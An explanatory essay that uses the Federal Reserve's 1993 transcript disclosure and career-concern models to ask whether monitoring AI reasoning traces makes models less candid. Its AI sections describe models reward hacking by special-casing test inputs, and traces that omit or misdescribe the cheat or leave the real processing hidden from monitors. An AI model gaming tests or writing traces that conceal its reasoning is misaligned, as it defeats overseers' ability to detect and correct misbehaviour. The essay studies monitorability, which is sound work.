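# Does watching a reasoner's deliberation make it less candid? Evidence from central bank transcripts and AI reasoning traces

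## Committees, reasoning models and what candour means

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets the country's interest rates and meets behind closed doors. In October 1993 its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings since the 1970s and that the public would probably get to read them. Economists have since treated the surprise as a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't plan but that changed whether people reasoning aloud expected strangers to read their words.

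A similar issue now arises with AI. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the companies that build them read this text for signs of misbehaviour. If reasoners are less forthcoming when they expect to be read, then reading their deliberation spoils some of the evidence it is meant to provide. Does watching a reasoner's deliberation make it less candid, and if so, which kinds of watching have this effect?

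Alan Greenspan, who chaired the FOMC in 1993, expected a bad result. He told Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The studies since then do not all agree, with him or with one another. Meade and Stasavage found in 2008 that members voiced less disagreement with the chair once they knew about the transcripts. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found signs of conformity too, but also signs of better preparation, and they judged the gain to be at least as important as the loss. Todd (2016), in *A Corollary of Accountability*, noticed a more formal tone in the later transcripts and still concluded that their release had done the Federal Reserve almost no harm. (Todd wrote that history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, which is hardly a disinterested party.)

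### Who sits on the FOMC and how it meets

Nineteen people have a seat on the committee. Seven are governors, who run the Federal Reserve's Board in Washington. The US President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered terms of 14 years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Who We Are*. Most governors serve less than 14 years, because a term belongs to the seat and a newcomer takes over what is left of it.

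The other twelve are the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, who serve five-year terms and are not chosen by elected officials. Each Bank has nine directors in three classes, and according to the Federal Reserve, the Class B and C directors appoint the president, subject to the governors' approval. Class A directors, who represent commercial banks, also helped choose the president until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the political scientist Sarah Binder told Marketplace (2019). The two groups therefore had different outsiders to impress in 1993, since a Reserve Bank president owed the job partly to bankers and a governor owed it to politicians.

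Twelve of the 19 vote at a time: the seven governors, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven presidents, who rotate yearly. The remaining seven presidents attend and join the debate. Official descriptions often reserve the word "member" for the twelve voters, but economists who study the transcripts usually count all 19, which makes more sense when the subject is what people say.

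The committee has long met eight times a year, twice the legal minimum. Under Kevin Warsh, the current chair, it will set interest rates at seven meetings in 2027 and six in 2028, and devote the others to strategy (Gerlach 2026, *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*).

Most of the research concerns Greenspan's years as chair, from 1987 to 2006, when meetings followed a settled order. Before each meeting, members received the staff's forecasts, an analysis of the policy options and a digest of business conditions in each region. The meeting opened with a briefing on financial markets. In the economic discussion that followed, staff presented their forecast and took questions, and members gave their views of the economy, drawing on weeks of information gathering. Greenspan tended to say little at this stage.

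In the policy discussion, a senior official set out several options without recommending any of them. Greenspan spoke first and said what he wanted to do, the others responded, and then the committee voted. By Hansen and colleagues' count, the economic discussion made up half of the words in the 149 meetings of the Greenspan era, and the policy discussion made up about a fifth.

A member can write a statement about the economy at home, but has to react to the chair's proposal more or less on the spot, with the chair listening. Hansen and colleagues therefore expected extra preparation to show up mainly in the economic discussion, and pressure to conform mainly in the policy discussion.

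Some persuasion also happened before the meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain his view of the outlook and his "leaning" on rates. These pre-meetings settled views off the record. The committee has kept close to the spirit of the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open decision-making by federal bodies, so a secret session of all 19 would be surprising. But Hansen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out private talks between two people. The governors had more opportunity for such talks than the presidents did, since they worked in the same buildings as the chair and most of the presidents were hundreds of miles away.

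### Four records of one meeting

A central bank can publish a decision statement, a vote, minutes or a verbatim transcript, and these vary widely in how much they reveal about members' reasoning. The FOMC meeting that ended on 28 October 2026 will eventually produce all four.

The decision statement comes out at 2 p.m. on the second day of a scheduled meeting. It announces what the committee has done and briefly justifies it in the committee's collective voice. Lately it has become very short, with no room for any individual's reasoning. Warsh's first statement, in June 2026, ran to 132 words, down from 341 in April (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*).

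The vote adds the names of members who were willing to oppose the decision formally. In October the committee voted 10–2 to hold its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, according to Gioino (2026), in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*. A tally like this doesn't show who had doubts but voted yes, and it leaves out the seven presidents without a vote. FOMC votes are usually close to unanimous even when the discussion was not, so several studies look for voiced dissent, meaning disagreement with the chair's proposal that a member states in discussion, however they eventually vote.

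The Federal Open Market Committee publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting. They list who attended, record each member's vote and summarise the arguments, according to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*. They usually attribute views to "some" or "several" participants without naming them, so readers can learn which considerations came up but seldom who raised them.

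Only the transcript does that, and it appears about five years later. Warsh told reporters in October that the committee "had a good discussion" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026), but outsiders won't be able to judge whether it did until about the end of 2031. The Federal Reserve defends the delay as a way to protect a "candid and free exchange of views".

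Even transcripts can differ from what was said. Since the 1994 meetings, staff have typed them up from the audio soon after each meeting and edited them lightly, and the speakers have then had several weeks to check them for accuracy. The earlier transcripts began as rough working papers for the people who wrote the minutes. Staff later tidied them for publication, but no past or present committee member reviewed them, and the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials* warns of remaining errors. This complicates research because the way the text was produced changed at almost the same time as the speakers' expectations. Light editing might explain a small shift in vocabulary, but probably not a large fall in dissent.

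### Reasoning traces and the people who read them

A language model produces text in small pieces, each depending on the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it acts or gives a final answer. That preliminary text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In it, the model might break a problem into parts, try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

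Reinforcement learning strongly shapes these traces. In the simplest version, the model attempts many problems and a program scores each final answer, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program doesn't grade the trace, but training still changes it, because ways of working that often lead to correct answers also become more common.

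Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this matters for safety. Developers train models to give final answers that look helpful and harmless. If the traces are not trained in the same way, they may contain things that training has removed from the answers, including an intention to misbehave. Models caught exploiting a flaw in a test have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces.

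The structure of these models also gives a reason to expect traces to be informative. Nearly all leading models at the time of that paper used the Transformer, a design that passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of text. A model can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing it down and reading it in again. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning but does not need to. Korbak and colleagues call these two cases necessity and propensity, and they trust traces much less in the second.

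Developers therefore use monitors, which are people or second models that read traces or actions to detect misbehaviour. When a monitor flags something, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its trace. It is never perfect, because some of the processing happens in the model's activations, the internal numerical states that no trace displays. A trace can therefore look harmless while leaving out the processing that matters.

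Developers can also score the trace itself, rewarding sound steps or penalising objectionable ones. Training an answer to please people may unintentionally change the style of the trace, because many of the same parameters produce both the trace and the answer.

### What counts as a loss of candour

Candour is the degree to which what a committee member or model says or writes reveals the considerations that drive its decision. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. A dull prepared speech is candid if it contains the member's real reasons, and a lively exchange full of interruptions can hide them. A candid reasoner can also be wrong. Most measurements in this field, such as speech length, the number of interruptions or the range of topics, are only indirect evidence of candour.

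Suppose a Reserve Bank president thinks the chair's proposed rate rise is too large because local firms have stopped hiring. The president could fail to be candid in three ways.

- **Saying less.** The president supports the rise and never mentions the firms.
- **Saying something untrue.** The president supports the rise and claims that the latest inflation figures were persuasive, when they were not.
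- **Reasoning where no record is kept.** The president telephones the chair the day before, they argue it out, and the meeting hears only a brief endorsement.

The silence and the telephone call could leave identical transcripts, but they affect the decision differently. After the call, the chair knows about the firms and may have trimmed the proposal, whereas after the silence nobody else on the committee knows about them. A fall in recorded dissent could therefore mean either that the committee has lost information or that the public can no longer see it, and readers can't tell which from the transcript alone. An untrue reason is even harder to detect, because that requires independent evidence of what the speaker really thought.

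The same division applies to models, with one adjustment. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program but instead writes code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Its trace might work through the code in detail but omit that the method is a cheat, or it might describe the cheat as a genuine repair. Or the decisive steps might take place in the activations, and the trace might have no effect on the answer. Omission and hidden processing look alike in a single trace, just as silence and the telephone call do in a transcript. But experimenters, unlike historians of the FOMC, can alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, Korbak and colleagues suggest, the written reasoning may be mostly a performance rather than a cause of the answer.

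### Three kinds of watching

"Watching" can also mean several things. In the weakest sense, a record of the deliberation exists. In a stronger sense, the reasoner knows it exists. In a still stronger sense, somebody rewards or punishes the reasoner for what the record shows.

Before October 1993, staff taped FOMC meetings, but most members believed that the tapes were later erased and did not know that typed copies were kept on file. Once they learned of the copies, they also had reason to think that journalists, politicians and future employers would judge them by their words, though only after five years. Nobody set a member's pay by the transcript, so any reward or punishment was vague and distant. But because members learned of the record and had reason to expect consequences at the same time, the Fed's experience cannot easily show how people behave when they know about a record and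 expect no consequences.

With models, an experimenter can test these effects separately. A developer can store traces and do nothing else, tell the model in its instructions that a monitor will read them, or use the monitor's verdict as a score in training. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues still listed as an open question whether a model's knowledge of monitoring would make its traces less revealing, but they were already concerned that scoring the traces would do so.

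A penalty affects what committee members say largely because they anticipate it and guard their words. Training can make penalised traces rarer and others more common without any such anticipation, whether or not the model has any information that a monitor exists.

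## How the Fed's hidden transcripts became public, 1976 to 1995

### Why the transcripts existed

Until 1976, staff wrote up each FOMC meeting in a Memorandum of Discussion, a narrative of roughly 100 pages that attributed views to members by name. The Fed released it after five years. It wasn't verbatim, but anyone who spoke at a meeting in 1970 could expect historians to learn roughly what they had said.

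A lawsuit led the Fed to end the Memorandum. In 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, sued for the records of two recent meetings under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal documents. Arthur Burns, then the chair, feared that the Memorandum's existence would invite more suits, and he persuaded the committee to abolish it in May 1976. The public got a document with phrases such as "a number of members felt". The one for January 1977 was 31 pages long, compared with 123 for the January 1976 Memorandum. Paul Volcker, then president of the New York Fed, warned that critics might accuse the committee of hiding more than it revealed.

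Staff had probably begun taping the meetings in late 1973 or early 1974, to help them write the Memorandum. They typed rough transcripts from the tapes and discarded the transcripts after use. Burns now told them to keep the transcripts, in case the Fed ever had to produce Memoranda for past meetings. The oldest one dates from 29 March 1976, the meeting at which Burns began to argue for abolishing the Memorandum. Staff went on reusing the tapes, but the typed copies eventually filled four locked file drawers near the chair's office. Stephen Axilrod, the Fed's top official on monetary policy until 1986, told The Washington Post that he had tried to get permission to destroy them. Nobody would give him permission, because President Nixon's secret tapes had made everyone nervous about destroying records. Todd pieces this history together from the transcripts, press reports and an internal Fed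 history by David Lindsey.

### October 1993

Henry Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat who criticized the Fed throughout his career in Congress, became chairman of the House Banking Committee in 1989. His 1993 bill would have let the US President appoint the Reserve Bank presidents and opened monetary policy to government auditors. He also wanted the Fed to videotape FOMC meetings and release the tapes after about two months.

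Leaks weakened the Fed's case for secrecy. It announced its decisions about six weeks after making them, yet between 1989 and 1993 The Wall Street Journal reported a third of them within a week of the meeting. Gonzalez summoned the governors and presidents to a hearing in October 1993 and asked them to describe any meeting notes or records they knew about.

On a conference call on 5 October, Greenspan told the other members how he planned to answer, and he mentioned unedited transcripts. Nobody seems to have noticed, and the members went on to discuss whether the committee should bring back the Memorandum. On 15 October he said more plainly that the staff had "raw, unedited transcripts" going back more than ten years. Silas Keehn, president of the Chicago Fed, said he would have to rewrite his testimony. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, had attended meetings as a staff member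 in the mid-1970s and had understood that staff recorded over the tapes and kept no transcripts. He said "who knows?" about whether people would have spoken differently had they known.

Greenspan disclosed the transcripts at the hearing on 19 October, but the disclosure was easy to miss. He said in his statement that staff prepared an unedited transcript and kept such documents "under lock and key". Most of the questions that followed were about the tapes, and he answered, correctly, that the Fed did not keep those. Someone who attended the hearing complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need 'Sunshine'* that Greenspan had not been clear enough for the House committee to understand. The Texas Observer (1994) reported that no Fed official had disclosed the tapes at all, but the text of Greenspan's statement contradicts this.

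Three days later a newsletter writer, Christopher Whalen, reported that a nearly complete set of transcripts existed. On 26 October Gonzalez accused the Fed of "a code of silence", and the story reached front pages across the country.

### What Greenspan expected publication to do

Greenspan had testified alone on 13 October, two days before the call that surprised his colleagues. He told the House committee that opening the meetings, or releasing a tape or transcript of them, would make them "nearly unproductive" (Greenspan 1993). He said that foreign central banks and private firms gave the Fed information in confidence, and members could not mention it if the public would read the record. Members would also avoid any remark that might unsettle financial markets. Discussion would become "self-censored", and unconventional proposals might never come up. He thought a delay would reduce this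 problem but not remove it.

Greenspan's remark about "bland pronouncements" was part of a related argument, which Hansen and colleagues quote at length. He described meetings in which members tried out ideas, rejected many of them and changed their minds as evidence came in. He thought such meetings could not work if members feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions would soon be made ...".

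The word "soon" matters here because Gonzalez wanted the tapes released in two months, and the committee ended up with a five-year delay. Five-year-old opinions about interest rates are of little use to traders, so Hansen and colleagues expect publication after that long to affect members mainly through concern for their reputations, and hardly at all through markets. Even if the five-year rule has done little harm, Greenspan could still have been right about a two-month one.

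Publication might also have pushed the half-formed ideas out of the meeting and into private talks with the chair beforehand.

Greenspan sounded less gloomy among his colleagues. Near the end of the 15 October call, he said that the more he listened, the more comfortable he felt about discussing the transcripts in public. He thought readers would find "an academic endeavor to get at the best policy" and no special interests at work.

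### From the old transcripts to future meetings

By November the FOMC had few options. The Fed's general counsel, Virgil Mattingly, had proposed writing new Memoranda from the old transcripts and then disposing of the transcripts. But the Federal Records Act covered the transcripts, and the National Archives had strong reservations. The Justice Department would not defend keeping the older transcripts secret, because it had just told agencies to apply "a strong presumption for disclosure" to FOIA requests. Gonzalez's committee could also subpoena the transcripts and publish them itself.

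On 16 November 1993 the FOMC agreed unanimously to release lightly edited transcripts of past meetings once they were five years old. Members had argued for delays ranging from three years to ten or more, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1993). Officially, the committee chose five years because a majority thought a shorter delay would harm its deliberations. Todd stresses the more practical reason that Greenspan and others thought the Justice Department would not support a longer delay. Several members were angry on behalf of predecessors who had believed they were speaking in private. Governor Lawrence Lindsey, who called five years his "26th choice", wanted the transcripts never to be released or, failing that, to be held for 30 years.

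The committee could not agree on what to do about future meetings. Members divided evenly among publishing edited transcripts, reviving the Memorandum and expanding the minutes. They could have avoided the problem by ending the recordings, but Greenspan said it was the wrong time to do that, and they postponed the decision while continuing to record.

The first batch of old transcripts, about 350 pages from the second half of 1988, came out in March 1994. By then Gonzalez's staff had found another 3,000 pages, covering 1976 to 1978, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, so the locked drawers had not held the only copies.

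The committee formally extended the policy to future meetings at its meeting of 31 January and 1 February 1995, although some accounts date the extension to February 1994. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1995) record the decision to release transcripts of "recent and future meetings" a full year at a time, with a five-year lag. The Federal Reserve's press release, *Formal disclosure procedures of Federal Open Market Committee policy decisions* (1995), is dated 2 February.

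The earlier date has some basis, because the committee described its decision as keeping the past year's procedures, including having speakers check new transcripts. The two reforms are also easy to confuse, because February 1994 was when the FOMC first announced a rate decision on the day it was made. But in August 1994 a subcommittee was still only recommending the five-year rule for future transcripts.

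The 1995 rules allow the chair to switch off the recorder for matters unrelated to monetary policy, such as personnel, as long as the transcript notes the gap. Greenspan had suggested that the committee might not want tapes of discussions like the October 1993 call. Boehne disagreed. Congressional staff had since listened to that tape, and he thought it had helped the Fed by showing there was no conspiracy.

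### Why economists call it a natural experiment

To find out how an audience changes what people say, a researcher needs to know how they talk when they expect no audience. This is usually hard to learn because private meetings leave no verbatim record, and people who know that one is being kept may already be talking to its future readers. Burns's order unintentionally made the comparison possible. It produced 17 years of transcripts of people who mostly did not know about them, followed by transcripts of the same committee, and at first largely the same people, after they had found out.

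The before-and-after comparison is also more reliable because the members did not choose the change. If a committee opened its records because its members had grown more cautious and now had little to hide, the comparison would wrongly attribute their earlier caution to openness. In 1993 the pressure came from outside, from Gonzalez and from the law on federal records. Most members also had no warning, so they had no reason to start guarding their words in advance, which would have made the effect of the change harder to detect.

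The surprise can also help to separate motives that look the same in any single meeting. A Reserve Bank president who argues for higher rates may think the economy needs them, or may want to seem competent to outsiders. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) build a model in which outsiders see only the committee's decision under the old regime and every member's recommendation under the new one. If members' underlying policy preferences are the same under both regimes, a change in their recommendations helps to show how much they value their reputations.

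The old regime was not quite as secret as this model assumes, since the Fed already published each member's vote by name. Iaryczower and colleagues also use data from 1970 onwards, and until 1976 members knew that the Memorandum would reveal their views after five years. Abolishing the Memorandum could in principle serve as a second experiment, with publicity removed instead of added, but the surviving transcripts start in March 1976, so nobody can compare members' exact words before and after.

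### Where the experiment is weak

Some people knew about the transcripts before October 1993, but exactly who is unclear. Todd thinks some governors had probably known for years. Whalen's newsletter, citing one unnamed source, reported that Governor Wayne Angell had used old transcripts to prepare for meetings. Greenspan told his colleagues on the 15 October call that he had learned of them roughly a year earlier, "in a sort of indirect way", and had assumed everyone knew. But he wrote in his 2007 memoir that he had learned of the complete transcripts only while preparing his testimony.

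The evidence that the Reserve Bank presidents did not know about the transcripts is better. Keehn and Boehne both sounded surprised on the call. A participant in the meetings from 1991 to 2004 later wrote in Forbes that the presidents "certainly" did not know, and that the small microphones in the table had seemed to be for amplification. The committee's minutes for November 1993 record that most participants had learned only recently that the transcripts survived.

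If a few governors did know about the transcripts, the studies probably understate the effect of publicity. Anyone already guarding their words had less room to change, which would shrink the average difference between the two periods. The bias is probably small, because a transcript in a locked drawer posed little threat to anyone's reputation.

The start date is also unclear. Between 16 November 1993 and the end of 1994, the committee held ten scheduled meetings at which members knew about the transcripts but had no settled rule on whether or when new ones would be published. They could guess that publication was likely, since the Fed was still taping its meetings and Congress was still pressing. Even when firmly promised, publication after five years may have felt remote. The Forbes contributor remembered five years as seeming "a very long time" and thought that the discussions had changed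 little, if at all. That is one person's recollection two decades later, and people may not notice that they have become more careful.

The hardest problem is that other things changed at almost the same time. In February 1994 the FOMC raised interest rates for the first time in five years and began to announce its rate changes on the same day. Members may argue differently about when to raise rates than about when to cut them, and a committee that has to announce its decision within hours may have other reasons to show agreement. Some members also left, and staff began to edit the transcripts differently. A simple comparison of averages before and after October 1993 mixes these changes with the effect of publicity. Hansen and colleagues therefore compare members with one another. A change in the economy affects all members, but publicity should matter most to newcomers because they still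 have to build a reputation.

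## Why observed experts might prepare more and disagree less

The idea that newcomers have the most to prove comes from the economics of career concerns, meaning the wish to appear capable to outsiders who judge from what they can observe. For an FOMC member, the reward might be a better job after the Fed or a good reputation among other experts. Economists have built many models of this motive, which predict different effects. In some, an audience makes people work harder, while in others it makes them hide or exaggerate what they know. The predictions differ mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about what outsiders can see and how well experts know their own ability.

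### Working harder for an audience

The standard model is Bengt Holmström's, first published in 1982. In it, nobody knows a manager's ability, including the manager. In each period the manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They pay each wage in advance, based on the ability they have inferred from past output, so a good result earns no bonus. The manager dislikes effort, and dislikes each extra unit more than the last, but still makes some effort because good output now raises the employers' estimate of ability and therefore later wages.

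The employers can work out how much effort a manager in this position will make, and they subtract it before judging ability. The manager still can't make less effort, because the employers would then subtract effort the manager never made and conclude that they had hired someone less able than they thought.

For a manager whose ability stays the same, the best level of effort satisfies a condition that Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, derives after fixing a slip in the original:

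g′(a_t) = Σ β^s × h_ε / (h_t + s × h_ε), added up over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on

- a_t is effort in period t, and g′(a_t) is the cost of one more unit of it.
- s counts the periods that follow, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the value now of one unit of wages a period later.
- h_t is the precision of the employers' existing belief about the manager's ability.
- h_ε is the precision of one period's output as evidence of ability.

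Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high number means little uncertainty. The fraction is how much one more unit of output now will still raise the employers' estimate s periods later. It gets smaller as s grows because the estimate also reflects newer evidence. Holmström's printed sum started one period too early, so it included a rise in a wage that employers had already paid. His main conclusions still hold after the correction.

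To simplify, suppose only the next wage matters and the manager values it as highly as money today, so β = 1. The right-hand side is then h_ε / (h_t + h_ε). Suppose also that a newcomer has h_t = 1, a veteran has h_t = 9, and publishing transcripts raises h_ε from 1 to 3.

| | Incentive at h_ε = 1 | Incentive at h_ε = 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (h_t = 1) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
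| Veteran (h_t = 9) | 1/10 = 0.10 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 0.15 |

Both should work harder. The newcomer's incentive rises by more, although the veteran's, which starts from very little, grows by a larger proportion.

The effect on the newcomer fades fairly quickly, because better evidence also establishes a reputation sooner. The incentive is 0.43 with transcripts and 0.33 without them in the newcomer's second period, and 0.30 against 0.25 in the third.

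Hansen and colleagues apply the model to the FOMC by treating effort as the time members spend studying the economy between meetings. The discipline effect is the extra preparation that an audience induces. Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that it matters much at the Fed, where governors and presidents have strong staffs and the decisions are important in their own right. They may be right that the effect is small, but even a good staff memo only helps a member who reads it and asks hard questions about it, so publicity could still encourage some effort.

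### Agreeing in order to look able

The manager in Holmström's model has no opinions to suppress. In later models, ability means seeing the truth more clearly than others do, and experts must choose whether to act on what they see.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore their own useful information. The argument assumes that able people tend to see the same thing because they see the truth, while less able people see noise. Managers therefore look abler when they agree than when they disagree. This gives someone who speaks second and is unsure of their own ability a good reason to echo the first speaker. Being wrong also does less harm to a person's reputation when others made the same mistake.

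Greenspan spoke first in the FOMC's policy discussion, so the others could echo him. If they did, the committee would never have heard what they privately knew.

Some evidence for this kind of behaviour comes from outside central banking. Hansen and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Hong, Kubik and Solomon, who found that stock analysts with less than three years' experience strayed less from the consensus forecast than more experienced analysts.

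People can also conform when no outsider is listening. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, recall the closed White House meetings that approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Arthur Schlesinger hesitated to raise his objections because he feared that the others would think it presumptuous for a college professor to argue with the heads of major government institutions. Committee members are one another's audience, so closed meetings don't guarantee candour, and publishing a transcript adds a second audience.

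### Seeing what an expert does and seeing how it turns out

An expert who works alone has no colleagues to copy, but can still do what the public expects an able person to do. Iaryczower and colleagues call this pandering. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, modeled it and found that an employer can be better off seeing less, depending on whether the employer sees the expert's action or only its consequence.

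Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it can describe a fund manager who must buy either a technology stock or a utility stock. Only one will do well, and each is equally likely to be that one. Half of all managers are able, and nobody knows which half. Every manager has a hunch about which stock will do well. An able manager's hunch is always right when the technology stock will do well, but right only half the time when the utility stock will. Other managers' hunches are right half the time in either case.

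Suppose investors see only whether the purchase succeeded. They put the chance that the manager is able at 0.60 after a success and about 0.33 after a failure. (Prat prints 0.40 for a failure, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) The manager wants to succeed and so follows the hunch, which is right five times in eight.

Now suppose investors also see which stock the manager bought, and expect managers to follow their hunches. If the manager bought the utility and technology won, the investors' estimate of the chance that the manager is able falls to zero, because an able manager would have bought technology. If the manager bought technology and it won, the estimate rises to 0.67. If the utility won, the estimate stays at 0.50 whichever stock the manager bought. Buying technology is therefore never worse for the manager's reputation and is sometimes much better, so every manager buys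 it, whatever the hunch. The success rate drops to one half, and the investors learn nothing about anyone's ability because all the managers make the same choice.

This example depends on one hunch being much better evidence of ability than the other. If able managers could also recognise a winning utility stock at least three-quarters of the time, managers could keep following their hunches while investors watched. Investors would then benefit from seeing the purchases, because the decisions would stay the same and they would learn more about which managers were able.

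In this model, only the fear of visible failure stops managers from pandering. Prat concludes that an institution shouldn't reveal an action before people can see its consequences, and notes that many countries' open-government laws have similar restrictions. Sweden, for instance, has the oldest freedom of information law, but gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the authorities have implemented it.

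By this reasoning, the FOMC's five-year delay is much safer than the two months Gonzalez wanted, because readers of an old transcript know what happened to the economy afterward. The comparison with a lone fund manager is limited, though, because published votes had already shown outsiders the members' actions, and the transcripts added a discussion, which a lone manager doesn't have.

### Experts who know how good they are

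The results so far depend on experts being unsure of their own ability. Confident experts may do the opposite. An economist with good reason to trust her own forecasts will sometimes back an unusual one that a less confident colleague would drop. Outsiders learn to associate unusual forecasts with ability, so a forecaster who knows he is mediocre can gain by making them too. Prendergast and Stole (1996) and Levy (2004) described behaviour of this kind.

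Ottaviani and Sørensen connected the two cases in 2006. As Hansen and colleagues summarise their result, experts who know nothing about their own ability move towards the view everyone already holds, while those who know a lot about it may exaggerate their private information to seem sure of themselves. An audience strengthens whichever tendency is present. Levy found in 2007 that publicity makes committee members who know their own ability contradict expectations more often.

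Prat also analysed experts who have some information about their own ability, and found that the pressure to conform weakened but the main results held. Iaryczower and colleagues add another motive, which they call mimicking, where members who lean towards high or low rates may hide that preference to look unbiased.

FOMC veterans have had more chances to find out how good their judgement is. Newcomers are more likely to be unsure of theirs, and they also have more to lose. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to governors". The same transcript could therefore make newcomers quieter and veterans bolder, and the committee's average behaviour might stay the same even if almost every member's had changed.

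### Three members and a united front

Herding requires someone to speak first. Visser and Swank ruled this out by assuming that committee members prepare their statements in advance and in effect speak at the same time. The members in their model still try to hide disagreement from the public.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) develops a three-member version with the FOMC in mind. The members decide whether to change the interest rate. They want the best result for the public, and they also want to look able. Each is able with some probability, here 0.5, and doesn't know whether they are. An able member always judges correctly whether conditions favour a change, while the others' judgments are no better than chance. The public never learns whether the decision was right.

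Suppose the three members start out so sceptical about changing the rate that a change is worthwhile only if all of them privately judge conditions to be favourable. This is the evidence needed for a change, not a voting rule. The formal voting rule doesn't matter in the closed meeting, because the members pool their information and then all want the same decision.

In private, the three tell one another the truth and then decide. If they change the rate, the public can infer that all three reached the same judgment, and its estimate of the probability that any one of them is able rises from 0.50 to about 0.64. If they leave the rate unchanged, the public can't tell whether they agreed that conditions were bad or disagreed, and the estimate falls to 0.46.

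The first figure takes a few steps to derive:

1. If conditions are favourable, each member says so with probability 0.75, which is 0.5 for being able plus half of the remaining 0.5 for a lucky guess. All three do so with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42.
2. If conditions are bad, each member wrongly judges them favourable with probability 0.25, and all three do so with probability of about 0.016.
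3. The two kinds of conditions are equally likely, so the overall chance of three favourable judgements is about 0.22.
4. The chance that all three are favourable and that a particular member is able is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75², or about 0.14. Dividing this by 0.22 gives 0.64.

Whatever they decide, all the members gain if the public thinks they agreed. This gives them a reason to keep even useful arguments private. Swank and colleagues quote Schultz, a former Fed governor, as saying, "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public".

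In this model, secrecy can also lead to worse decisions, even when committee members are perfectly candid with each other. If only two of the three judge conditions favourable, they should leave the rate alone, but changing it would give them the reputation of a unanimous committee. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes make the unjustified change. They can't do it every time, because the public would then stop treating a change as a sign of agreement.

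Members' temptation to distort the decision depends on how much evidence a rate change requires. If two favourable judgements out of three are enough, changing the rate implies no more agreement than leaving it alone. Members then have no reason to distort the decision, though they still want to hide their disagreements.

### Why a transcript invites a pre-meeting

If the public can read the whole debate, it can see who agreed with whom instead of guessing from the decision. With the same prior of 0.5, its estimate of each member's ability is 0.64 if all three agree. If one disagrees, the estimate is 0.17 for that member and 0.50 for each of the other two.

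In this model, members still report their judgements honestly when the debate is published. Able members see the same truth, so each member's own judgement is the best available clue to what the others will say. A member who reports honestly can expect a reputation of 0.50 on average, while one who reports the opposite can expect about 0.38. Members also have no reason to distort the decision, because it can't improve anyone's reputation once the debate is on the record. If nobody could talk beforehand, publishing the debate would give the public better information and undistorted decisions.

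But members can talk beforehand. Swank and colleagues call two of the three members governors, who work in the same city and can easily meet in private, and the third a president, who lives elsewhere. Suppose the governors find that they disagree. If they take the disagreement into the recorded meeting, the president will side with one of them. Each governor has an even chance of being in the majority, which gives 0.50, or alone, which gives 0.17, for an average of 0.33. If they agree on a common position first, the president will either share it, which gives each governor 0.64, or oppose it, which gives each 0.50, for an average of 0.57.

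Some of the harm from this falls on the president, who is always in the majority when the governors disagree openly but may be the one who looks foolish when they unite.

These figures assume that outsiders don't suspect a pre-meeting. Those who do will give less weight to the governors' agreement, especially agreement not to change the rate, because they expect governors who disagree to keep the rate unchanged by default.

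Whether the pre-meeting harms the decision again depends on how many favourable judgements a change requires. If it requires three, a split between the governors already rules it out, so the president's view wouldn't have mattered. If it requires two, the president's view should decide the matter when the governors are split, but their agreed line outweighs it, and the committee loses information that an honest debate would have used. The governors dislike this loss too, so they hold the pre-meeting only if they care enough about their reputations.

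If all three members could attend the pre-meeting, they would debate there in secret as before and merely display agreement in the recorded meeting. Swank and colleagues think a pre-meeting of only some members is typically worse for the public than a closed meeting. But their results show that the closed meeting can produce the worse distortion when a change needs all three favourable judgements and members care a great deal about their reputations.

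Greenspan had predicted that publicity would encourage "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions". According to Meyer's memoir, Greenspan's private visits to the governors later gave way to a Board meeting on Monday, the day before the FOMC met. Meyer found this discussion, which the Reserve Bank presidents did not attend, "a much truer give-and-take" than the FOMC meeting. This fits the model closely, but Meyer joined the Board in 1996, so his recollections can't show whether the transcripts caused the pre-meetings or whether governors had always talked this way.

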